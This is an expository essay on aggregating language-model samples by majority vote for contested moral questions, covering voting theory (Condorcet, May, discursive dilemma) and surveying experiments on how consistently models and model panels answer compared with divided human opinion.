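If s is 60% and p is 80%, A's expected share of the vote is 56%. Mistakes move the expected result closer to an even split, but they don't reverse the majority as long as p is above 50%. A 52 to 48 vote could therefore come from a population in which A is better for 53% of people (if p is 80%) or for 60% (if p is 60%).

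The majority in such a vote is good evidence that A is better than B for more people, but it does not show that A is better overall. If 52 people each gain one unit from A and 48 each lose ten, A wins the vote and leaves the group 428 units worse off. The result can also change when people join or leave the group. Many of the 48 votes may come from people for whom B is better (about 37 if p is 80%, and 24 if p is 60%), and discarding the 48 removes the evidence that anyone is worse off under A.

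These theorems don't apply to a model's samples, because fifteen samples are not fifteen people with interests of their own. A majority among them therefore doesn't show what is better for most people. At most, the samples could all be judgments about what one particular user's values imply. Condorcet's theorem would then apply again, with a different correct answer for each user. But a short question rarely contains much information about the user's values, and a 52 to 48 split may result from that missing information. If the system showed both answers, the user could supply it.

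### May's theorem

Majority voting can also be defended without assuming that there is a correct answer. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, contrast the epistemic view of democracy, on which a vote should find the right outcome, with the procedural view, on which an outcome is right because a proper procedure produced it. Someone who doubts that moral questions have answers may find voting even more appropriate. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a 1992 abortion case, quoted by Waldron, that "Value judgments, after all, should be voted on, not dictated", by which he meant voted on by the people.

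The best-known result of this kind is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). It concerns a choice between two options, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states its four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
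- Anonymity: the result stays the same if voters trade votes with one another.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters switch to an option and nobody else changes, the result cannot move against that option, and a tie turns into a win for it.

May proved that majority rule satisfies all four conditions and that no other rule does. With fourteen voters, for example, anonymity means that only the count matters. If the vote is seven to seven and everyone switches sides, the count doesn't change, so the result can't change either. But neutrality requires the result to switch, so it must be a tie. Positive responsiveness then gives the win to whichever side gains a vote, so a side with eight or more votes wins. The argument for an odd number of voters is similar.

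Every other rule breaks at least one condition. Giving experts extra votes breaks anonymity. Requiring two thirds to change a law breaks neutrality, because the existing law wins by default. Requiring two thirds for a decision either way breaks positive responsiveness, since one more vote may leave a deadlock in place. The alphabetical tie-break some developers use when counting samples breaks neutrality too.

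Another defence, the Rae-Taylor theorem, is based on how many voters get what they want. Suppose each voter gains one unit if the result matches their vote and nothing otherwise, and is equally likely beforehand to prefer either option. Majority rule then gives every voter the highest expected gain. In 2010, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey extended the result to voters with different stakes, showing that the total gain is highest if each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake.

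### Whether samples can be treated unfairly

These defences of majority voting appeal to fairness or benefit to the voters. Waldron finds that they were designed for citizens and mostly don't work for judges. Citizens must count equally in a democracy, but it is less obvious why a new justice's vote should weigh as much as a senior colleague's. The argument from benefit to the voters fails completely, because the justices decide for more than 300 million people and no ethical theory holds that society should aim for the greatest happiness of the greatest number of judges.

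The fairness argument is even weaker for samples. A sample has nothing to gain or lose from the result, so under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule every vote would have a weight of zero. A developer also doesn't wrong a sample by discarding it. A vote over samples can satisfy all four of May's conditions without being fair to anyone, because the samples it treats equally have no claim to equal treatment. The people who hold the competing views may well have such a claim, but the vote doesn't count them, so a view that half the public holds might appear in 48% of a model's samples or in none.

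Neutrality may still matter, since a system that always favoured one side in close cases would be unfair to people on the other, but majority voting is a poor way to avoid this. Waldron mentions lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one ballot, drawn at random, decides. Ben Saunders, who defends it, calls it egalitarian because each voter has the same chance of being decisive. A chatbot that draws a single sample per question works the same way. If a million users ask the question that splits 52 to 48, about 520,000 will get A and 480,000 will get B. If the system instead takes a majority vote over a very large number of samples each time, nearly all of them will get A. That is the purpose of voting on an arithmetic problem, but on a contested value question it means that the minority answer reaches fewer people than it would without a vote.

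Waldron's colleagues usually defended majority decision as efficient, and he replied that tossing a coin is more efficient still. However, a second toss may come out the other way, whereas a court's majority tends to hold. A fifteen-sample vote on the 52 to 48 question is almost as unstable as a coin toss, since two such votes give opposite winners 49% of the time.

### Majorities that contradict each other

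The examples so far involve a single question with two answers. When questions are linked, majority voting can produce a set of answers that no voter would accept, as in the discursive dilemma.

Suppose three sampled answers address whether it is acceptable to read a partner's messages when you suspect an affair. In all three, it is acceptable if and only if two moral premises both hold.

| | Strong suspicion weakens the partner's claim to privacy | Looking in secret is acceptable without asking first | Reading the messages is acceptable |
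|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Sample 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each sample is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A user who asked the three questions separately would get contradictory answers.

A user who asks only about the conclusion sees "No", followed by the reason from sample 2 or sample 3. Either way, the other two samples contradict that reason. Sample 2's reason is that the secrecy is objectionable, but samples 1 and 3 accept the secrecy. Sample 3's reason is that suspicion doesn't weaken privacy, but according to samples 1 and 2 it does. To see this disagreement, the user would need the votes on the premises as well as the 2 to 1 split on the conclusion.

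A developer could instead hold a vote on each premise and derive the conclusion from the results, which here gives "Yes". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which method is more reliable depends roughly on whether voters are more competent about the premises or about the conclusion. Suppose there are correct answers, and fifteen samples each judge each premise correctly 70% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, a sample gets both right only 49% of the time, so a vote on the conclusion is right 47% of the time, while votes on the premises give the correct conclusion 90% of the time. If only one premise is true, a vote on the conclusion is right over 99% of the time, and votes on the premises give the correct conclusion about 95% of the time. If moral premises have no correct answers, this comparison gives no reason to prefer either method, although the two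 can give opposite verdicts.

Condorcet discovered a related problem with rankings. Suppose three samples rank three policies for allocating donor kidneys.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Sickest patients | Most years of life gained | Longest wait |
| Sample 2 | Most years of life gained | Longest wait | Sickest patients |
| Sample 3 | Longest wait | Sickest patients | Most years of life gained |

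Two of the three samples rank treating the sickest above maximising years of life, two rank maximising years of life above rewarding the longest wait, and two rank rewarding the longest wait above treating the sickest. Whichever policy a system picks, a majority of the samples rank another policy above it. If the system compares two policies and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. If it counts only first choices, all three tie and the result depends on the tie-break rule.

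Reporting only the winner of each comparison hides the cycle. Three users who each ask about a different pair would get three answers that look sound on their own, and none of them could tell that the answers form a cycle. More samples wouldn't help, because if the model produces these three rankings equally often, each comparison settles at a stable majority of 67 to 33.

Cycles occur only when voters disagree in a particular pattern. If every ranking of three options is equally likely, about 9% of large votes contain a cycle, but they are much rarer in large real elections. A model that nearly always gives the same ranking won't produce them. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet five conditions that each seem reasonable.

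The choice of voting rule matters most when there is no correct answer. List and Goodin found that, in reasonably large groups, the commonly recommended rules are about equally good at finding a correct answer if one exists. If none exists, rules that give different results can't be compared by accuracy, and somebody has to choose between them on other grounds.

### Deciding and reporting

Sometimes a system has to pick one option. A moderation system must either remove a comment or leave it up, and an appeal court must decide a case even when its judges disagree. A majority vote over samples may then be a reasonable way to choose, even when the majority is narrow and nobody can say whether it is right.

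A group can pick an option without hiding the vote. Common-law courts, such as those of the United States and England, decide by majority and publish the dissenting opinions. Waldron notes that most civil-law systems instead present a single judgment, so the public doesn't see that the outcome depended on a count, though the judges may well have voted in private. Only the common-law practice lets the losing side read the arguments that nearly prevailed and see how close the law is to changing. Some US states also require more than a bare majority of judges to strike down a law.

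Waldron borrows the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's distinction between majority decision, a technical device for settling a matter, and majority rule, in which the majority goes on to eliminate the opposing minority. A moderation system that acts on an 8 to 7 vote and logs the count is using majority decision. If it deletes the seven dissenting votes, later reviewers won't be able to tell that the decision was close.

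Most people who ask a chatbot a moral question do not need it to decide for them. Someone who suspects their partner of an affair, for example, can hear the arguments on both sides and then decide whether to read the partner's messages. The need for a decision justifies a majority vote only when the system itself has to act.

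## Experiments that ask one model the same question many times

Researchers can test whether a model's answers include both sides of a contested question, such as whether to read a partner's messages, by asking it the question many times and comparing how its answers divide with how people divide. In most of these experiments, the model's answers agree with each other far more than people's do.

### Advice on which people split evenly

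Taubenfeld and colleagues made the comparison with a test they call STAR. They took 260 statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, kept the 155 that could be turned into advice, and had Google's Gemini 3 model write sixteen short requests for advice around each. Every request offers two actions, one in line with the statement and one against it. In one request, the user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't yet checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked that each request posed a real dilemma, which left 2,262 requests, and ten other people then said which action was better.

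The researchers gave each scenario to 25 models, 20 times per model at temperature 1, and used another model to sort the replies by the action they recommended. Agreement is the share of a model's replies that recommend the more common action, so it ranges from 50% for an even split to 100%. On scenarios where people were evenly divided, mean agreement within a model exceeded 91%, or about 18 of 20 replies recommending the same action. If a fair coin toss decided each reply, agreement would average 59%.

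A panel of ten people is small enough to split five to five about 10% of the time even if the public leans 70 to 30, so opinion on some scenarios is less evenly divided than it looks. That makes the gap between people and models look somewhat larger than it is, but 91% is well above 70% too. The annotators, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, could also call the two actions about equal, an option the models didn't have. They did so in 7% of their answers, and leaving those out didn't change the main results.

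A more serious objection is that sampling a model 20 times is more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people, and one person would probably repeat the same advice too. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore took one reply from each of ten models from different families, to match the ten annotators. Agreement among the ten models never fell below 83%, however divided people were, whereas ten coin tosses would average 62% agreement. Someone who tries a second assistant hoping for a different view will usually get the same one. The researchers don't claim that an assistant should draw its advice at random from the public's opinions, and they leave open what it should do when people really disagree.

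Across samples, a model can also consistently give an answer that nearly everyone disagrees with. Some of the strongest models leaned the other way in 15% to 20% of scenarios where at least 80% of people preferred one action. All the annotators would have passed up the Iceland deal, but xAI's Grok 4 recommended booking at once. Nine in ten thought a manager whose team was panicking about layoffs should hide their own fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

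### What the instruction to choose removes

STAR's prompt limited each reply to two sentences and required the model to recommend exactly one of the two actions. In early trials without this rule, most models often replied that either option was possible. So in ordinary use, some of the disagreement appears within a single reply, as an explanation of why one might choose either action. The rule removed such explanations, and the disagreement mostly did not reappear as differences among the twenty replies.

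When people divide 50 to 50 on a question, the side the model chooses less often gets less than 9% of the samples on average. That side has lost at least 41 of its 50 percentage points before the vote, and the vote removes the rest. Publishing the vote shares would recover less than nine points. Majority voting needs a fixed set of answers, so it depends on an instruction of this kind. These figures suggest that a developer who wanted readers to see the disagreement would do better to drop the instruction than to keep it and report the vote shares.

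Allowing a model to express indecision may not be enough to make it do so. *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a 2025 paper, compared people with models on dilemmas about which patient should receive a transplant, and allowed both to express indecision. People often did when the considerations were closely balanced, but models hardly ever did. By contrast, about a fifth of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's unstructured replies gave no verdict. Models apparently leave a matter open more readily when they are only told about a problem than when they are asked to judge it and allowed to express indecision.

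### Real dilemmas with more people behind them

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in dilemmas people had actually faced. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 posts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used, with about 32 human judgments per post. In one, the poster can afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but has two children to think of. Because models' training data probably includes the forum, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each post as a plain account, and kept only the 7.2% in which it never identified the forum's style.

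In one study, researchers asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. They then compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of model samples that did. Across all dilemmas, the difference averaged 25 percentage points for the GPT models, which came closest to people, and 28 for the Claude models. When nearly all people agreed on a verdict, the models mostly gave the same one. When people were split about evenly, the difference rose to 34 points for the GPT models, so a question that split people 50 to 50 split the samples roughly 84 to 16. Mixing samples from all the models reduced the difference only to about 30 points.

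A 16% minority would usually get two or three votes out of fifteen, so a published count would give readers some warning here, though it would badly understate the disagreement. The split among Reddit users shows that many people take each side, but it isn't a survey of the public, because users choose which posts to answer and can read one another's replies.

Russo and colleagues also sorted the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations into 60 kinds, such as autonomy, honesty and inclusivity. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. If a system printed the best argument from the losing samples beside the argument for the winning verdict, readers would see both verdicts but only a narrow selection of the reasons people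 give for them.

Models can produce the missing answers, but asking the plain question repeatedly does not bring them out. When the researchers told models to reason from values drawn at random from those that people raise on the topic, the match with human verdicts improved by 64.3%.

### Asking for the split instead of counting it

A developer could also ask the model how people would divide, instead of counting its repeated answers. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared the two methods in 120 settings, combining four model sizes, three ways of reasoning, five datasets, and prompts with and without worked examples. The datasets record how several people labelled the same item for hate speech, for emotion, or for which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. None of these tasks is a moral dilemma, although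 judging whether a comment is hateful comes close.

In the first method, the model stated the proportion of annotators who would apply a label. In the second, it named the label annotators were most likely to choose. The researchers sampled ten answers this way and used each label's share of them as the estimate.

Ni and colleagues tested whether the estimates identified the items that divide people. They measured disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of annotators who apply the label. This is largest when p is one half and zero when everyone agrees. They computed it from the human labels and from the model's estimates, and correlated the two. Stated proportions gave a higher correlation than counting samples in 95% of settings. They were also closer to the true proportions in 92.5% of settings, and in 98.3% on strongly contested items alone. Counting samples was better at identifying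 the majority label, where stated proportions did better in only 28.3% of settings.

The comparison puts counting at a slight disadvantage. A model that knows annotators split 60 to 40 and is asked for the most likely label should give the same label ten times out of ten. But majority voting has the same flaw, since it also asks for the single best answer in every sample. Ni and colleagues give the example of a label that 60% of people choose. A model that predicts this label with complete certainty identifies the majority correctly but gives no indication of the other 40%.

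Stated proportions were still not very accurate. On the strongly contested items, between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority, so always answering "half" would have given an error of at most 17 percentage points. The models' stated proportions, averaged over model sizes, were off by 19 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and the prompt. The models were given no indication that these items came from a contested set. Two much smaller models trained on thousands of human labels did better on most of the data.

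Models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers were particularly poor at this, beating their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on the contested items. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way. The ordinary model more often took into account that annotators have different backgrounds.

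### How often a verdict changes between runs

A user may care more about whether the model would give the same answer tomorrow than about what the public thinks. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this by running 2,939 Reddit dilemmas three times through each of four models, at temperature 0.4 and with five possible verdicts. The three verdicts were not all the same in 3.9% of dilemmas for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% for Qwen2.5 72B and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. When three runs split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the chance that a second run changes the verdict is about two thirds of these figures, or roughly 3% to 9%.

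Some models rarely change their answers when the same question is repeated weeks later. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Haiku gave the same answer to identical moral prompts 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. A model named Luna matched its earlier answer 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days.

Other results look less consistent. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) ran each dilemma 100 times per model at temperature 0.7. The dilemmas set many people against few, young against old, or higher status against lower. All 100 choices matched in only 52.4% of the 576 combinations of model and dilemma. The figure was 64% for GPT-4o and 33% for Mistral Large. By type of dilemma, it was 70% for many against few and 40% for young against old.

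Much of the contrast with van Nuenen and Sachdeva comes from the number of runs. A model that gives its less common answer 2% of the time will give the same answer in all of three runs 94% of the time, but in all of a hundred runs only 13% of the time. More runs therefore reveal more disagreement, though disagreement this rare almost never changes the majority answer.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model versions rated moral questions about healthcare ten times each. The most common rating made up a median of 63% to 84% of a model's answers, depending on the question. The scales had five or seven points, so many of the other answers may have been neighbouring ratings rather than opposite views. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports six repeats of each moral or subjective scenario. The four models were generally consistent, and OpenAI's o3 gave the most scattered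 answers.

Rerun rates like these are also a useful baseline for other experiments. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the majority verdict from three samples with a model's reasoning mode on to the majority verdict from three with it off. The verdict differed in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of those verdicts might also have changed in a rerun with the same setting.

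On this evidence, the 8 to 7 vote over the partner's messages would be unusual. A model is much more likely to give one answer by a wide margin, and to keep doing so, even on a question that may well divide people evenly.

### One wording at a time

A vote over repeated runs of one prompt measures only the variation from random sampling. Real users describe the same problem in different words, which can affect the answer much more. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, trivial edits to a dilemma changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than reruns alone would. Retelling the story from another point of view, with the facts unchanged, changed 24.3% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%.

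Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when nothing changed, but this move changed 39% of its verdicts, the largest share of any model. Its votes would still have looked the most decisive of the four with the instructions in either place.

In one of the dilemmas, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine has often made her very anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. After the researchers replaced the closing question, which asked whether the narrator was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed the narrator.

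Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, tested how consistently models respond to opposed framings of public controversies. They built about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's sections on criticism and scandals. Each pair contains one request to explain why the model believes one side and another to explain why it believes the opposite. For sweatshops in Bangladesh, the model has to explain in one reply why they are bad for workers and in the other why they are a necessary and even beneficial part of development. A judge model rates how far the two replies agree, and the ratings give each model a score from 0 to 100. Refusing both prompts counts as full agreement, and refusing only one counts as half.

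The chat models scored from 7 to 69. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest, partly because it refused both prompts in 15% of pairs and one prompt in 30%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 with far fewer refusals. GPT-4o scored 25 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. The scale is also narrower than it looks, because in a check by Gupta and colleagues, the judge gave 82 to pairs of replies written to agree completely, while human raters gave them 99.

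A model can score low without its values shifting, because the prompts say which side to argue and a model that follows instructions will argue both. The reason hardly matters to someone reading a vote, though. If all fifteen samples from the first sweatshop prompt condemned sweatshops and all fifteen from the second defended them, two users with opposite views would each get a unanimous vote in their own favour. Only a vote across several wordings would reveal this, and a larger sample or a published vote share would not.

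### When samples agree on a wrong answer

Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether a larger vote share means an answer is more likely to be right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test that Bahuguna used. Vote share was always positively correlated with correctness, but only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

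The full GPT-4.1 model agreed with itself most on the science questions and was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. In 77% of its votes on these questions, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that the model's choices depended partly on an option's position in the list, which explains part of the agreement. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed, they were wrong 39% of the time without written reasoning and 28% of the time when the model reasoned in writing first.

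Bahuguna's two small models did no better. On the questions where their samples agreed most, the majority was right 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other. For the first model, he also compared the probability of each sample's chosen option with that of the next most probable option. In samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen option was typically more than 700 million times as probable as the runner-up. By the time the model wrote down a dissenting answer, its reasoning had made any other choice very unlikely, so a program cannot identify the mistaken samples by looking for low-confidence answers.

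In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. On balance, voting helped about as much with reasoning as without it, relative to the errors left to correct.

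Vote share was a better guide to correctness in Althoubi's experiments than in Ding's. With reasoning on, a right answer from the smaller model had more agreement behind it than a wrong one about 92% of the time on one set of mathematics problems, and 81% on the other four benchmarks. Some of the difference is probably because Althoubi's models were often right, while Ding's got their questions wrong about half the time or more. Althoubi also tried giving confident samples more weight, but none of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model reliably beat a plain majority vote.

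Samples can also agree on a wrong answer simply because it is the model's most likely answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* measured how much of the agreement this explains. The researchers estimated the model's most likely wrong answers from some runs and used them to simulate the votes in others. For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement on wrong answers. For the GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81% to 93% of it on science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics.

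When questions have an answer key, a developer can check how often the model's most common answer is right and discount a large vote share accordingly. Developers can't do this for contested value questions, and in STAR, a large vote share for one answer did not indicate that people agreed.

### Whether close votes fall mostly on value questions

No published study appears to have sampled one model repeatedly on matched factual and value questions and counted the close votes to test whether a close vote is a good sign that a question is contested. Some of the experiments already described report how many samples gave the most common answer.

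| Questions | Possible answers | Samples per question | Share for the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on which people split evenly (Taubenfeld and colleagues) | 2 | 20 | over 91% on average |
| Healthcare ethics (*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*) | 5 or 7 | 10 | 63% to 84%, by question |
| Graduate-level science (Ding) | 4 | 50 | 76% to 89%, by model and prompt |
| Competition mathematics (Ding) | 1,000 | 50 | 39% to 61%, by model and prompt |

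Samples agree most on the advice scenarios that divide people most, and least on mathematics. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the models differ and because answers can vary more when there are a thousand to choose from. An answer with a 40% share may be nearly tied with one other answer or well ahead of a dozen.

Still, close votes occur in mathematics. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026), the winner led by two votes or fewer in 158 of 570 seven-sample votes on mathematics problems. In the runs Ding analysed, answers tied for first place among the 50 samples 7.5% of the time on AIME, but only 0.8% on the science questions.

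Close calls are also common when models judge the quality of other models' answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge model compared each pair of chatbot replies ten times at temperature zero. Its preference changed at least once in 12.5% of comparisons on one benchmark and 13.5% on another, and on those pairs any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that such verdicts flip 13.6% of the time on average, more often than van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models changed their moral verdicts. Close calls occur even in grading chemistry answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), about 3% of one model's chemistry verdicts changed over five runs, all on items where its average probability of a pass was within 0.1 of one half.

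GPT-4.1 was tested in both a factual and a moral experiment, which allows a rough comparison within one model. Its most common answer to each of Ding's science questions made up 89% of the samples on average, so three samples on the same question would all match at most 89% of the time. On van Nuenen and Sachdeva's dilemmas, its three verdicts matched more often, 96.1% of the time. But Ding sampled at temperature 1 and van Nuenen and Sachdeva at 0.4, and a lower temperature makes answers more uniform whatever the subject.

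The opposing evidence comes from studies that varied something besides the random sampling. Moore and colleagues found that Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, although the gap for GPT-4o was only about 17%. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) reports that models' factual answers varied more between users of different backgrounds when the topic was politically contested. Both results suggest that controversy makes answers easier to change, but they don't show that fifteen samples of one prompt would disagree.

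Within a set of moral dilemmas, a divided vote does seem to be informative. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew fifteen samples on each of 200 dilemmas and found that the more the verdicts varied, the more likely an edit to the story was to change the outcome. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed in 54% of cases, and verdicts that blamed only the other person changed in 9%. A close vote can therefore help identify verdicts that are easily changed, provided the questions are already known to be moral ones. It would be a poor way to find moral questions in the first place, because it would flag many hard math problems and miss most of the scenarios on which STAR's annotators were evenly divided.

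## Experiments that poll several different models

Some products now put questions that divide people to several models, which companies have trained on different data and in different ways. Earlier results give little reason to expect such a panel to add views that repeated samples of one model leave out. In STAR, ten different models mostly gave the same advice even where people were evenly split, and Russo and colleagues found that mixing samples from ten models brought the answers only slightly closer to human opinion. Studies of panels, most of them on questions with known correct answers, help explain why extra models add so little.

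### Nine models worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple gave 1,000 items to nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each item contains two statements, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, given "A man carries a guitar onto a stage", some people would say that "The man is a musician" follows, and others that it only might be true. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer.

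By that standard the models were wrong 28% to 36% of the time. To find out whether they were wrong on the same items, Kohli recorded each model's results as a list of ones (errors) and zeros (right answers), then correlated the lists for all 36 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.391, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. Putting nine votes and this correlation into the formula for the effective number of votes gives

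9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

More models of the same kind would add little, because five are already worth 1.96 independent votes and the upper limit at this correlation is about 2.6. Human panels do better. Kohli estimated that ten randomly drawn human labels per item are worth 5.8 independent votes. They are worth fewer than ten because everyone errs more often on the harder items.

Kohli also simulated a panel whose members made the same kinds of mistakes as the real models, and just as often, but independently of one another. The simulation accounted for some items dividing people more than others. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time and the real one 72.0%, a shortfall of 22 percentage points. The best of the nine models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time on its own. On two similar datasets, the shortfalls were 14 and 8 points, and the best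 single model beat the panel on both.

All nine models gave the same label to 319 items. If their errors were independent, such unanimous answers would be wrong about 0.02% of the time, but they were wrong 9.1% of the time. By a rough calculation, agreement among Kohli's nine models was about as reliable as agreement between two independent judges. If each judge were right 67.5% of the time, the average for these models, and their errors fell evenly on the two wrong labels, they would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed, compared with 91% for the nine models.

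Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Having the models reason in writing first lowered it to 1.94. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either, since errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

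### Split panels and split people

A panel with correlated errors could still be useful if it split on the items that divide people. For each item, Kohli measured how evenly the models' nine votes were distributed over the three labels, and did the same for the hundred human labels. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.301. The panel split somewhat more on items that divide people, but the link is weak, so the panel's vote alone reveals little about how far people agree.

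The sizes of the splits didn't match well either. On the third of items that divided people most, an average of 34.5% of the panel's votes would have to move to another label to match the human shares. On the third that divided people least, the figure was 19.2%. Part of this mismatch comes from the panel having only nine votes. If the public splits 45 to 35 to 20, the votes of nine people drawn at random will miss those shares by about 18% on average, a little over half the panel's 34.5%.

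These items test how people read sentences rather than what they value, but as with value questions, scoring against the human majority treats the minority as wrong. Across the three datasets, 28 items had two labels tied for first place. On one, 49 people chose "neutral", 49 chose "contradiction" and 2 chose "entailment". The dataset's software broke such ties in favour of whichever label it had counted first, so a model that gave the other 49 people's answer was marked wrong. Reversing all 28 ties barely changes the results, but less even splits are common. On the 51 items that all nine models missed, an average of 35% of people had given the panel's answer, and on 22 of these items no label had received half of the human votes.

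Some of the correlation between "errors" may therefore come from the nine models siding with the same human minority. That would make the panel more accurate than it looks, but no better at representing disagreement, because all nine models still take the same side. Ambiguity can't fully explain the correlation, though, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The models also tend to see contradictions. The panel answered "contradiction" on 26 of the 51 items, while this was people's most common label on only 16.5% of all items.

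### Shared mistakes about law, opposite mistakes about weight

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, any two would have matched a third of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

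Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but their figures support a milder conclusion. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored only about 0.75. A developer who can't tell which model is best would gain about ten points on average by taking a vote. Using the best model instead would require an answer key to identify it, and contested value questions don't have one.

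One of the five questions that every model missed asks when criminal law begins to protect life. Manrique and colleagues list the likely cause as "contested doctrine". The exam counts this as fifteen errors, but the answer key may record only one side of a dispute among lawyers. Other questions that every model missed had more mundane causes. For example, one asked about a government resolution, but the prompt left out its text.

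Polling different models does help when their errors point in opposite directions. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the weights of people and objects and the prices of products from photographs. For people's weights, two of the models tended to guess too low and the third too high, so the median was often closer to the truth. On average, the median of the three models' estimates was more accurate than 68% of individual guesses. Sampling one model repeatedly at higher temperatures brought no significant benefit. On a value question, models with opposite leanings would at least produce a visible split, but the models in STAR mostly leaned the same way.

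### Labels that people apply differently

Identifying hate speech comes closer to answering a contested value question than judging whether one sentence follows from another does. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, collected nearly 100,000 posts on X about the 2024 US election. The study used six models to check each post for conspiracy theories, hate speech, speculation, satire and sensationalism. Crowd workers checked 1,000 of the posts for the same categories, with three workers per post.

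The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The table omits sensationalism, whose published average lies outside its published range.

| Category | Two people | Two models | Majority of three models with majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
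| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

Models agree with one another far more than people do. Even on satire, where models agree least, two models agree more than two people do on conspiracy, where people agree most. The models' vote matches the people's vote fairly well on conspiracy but poorly on speculation and satire.

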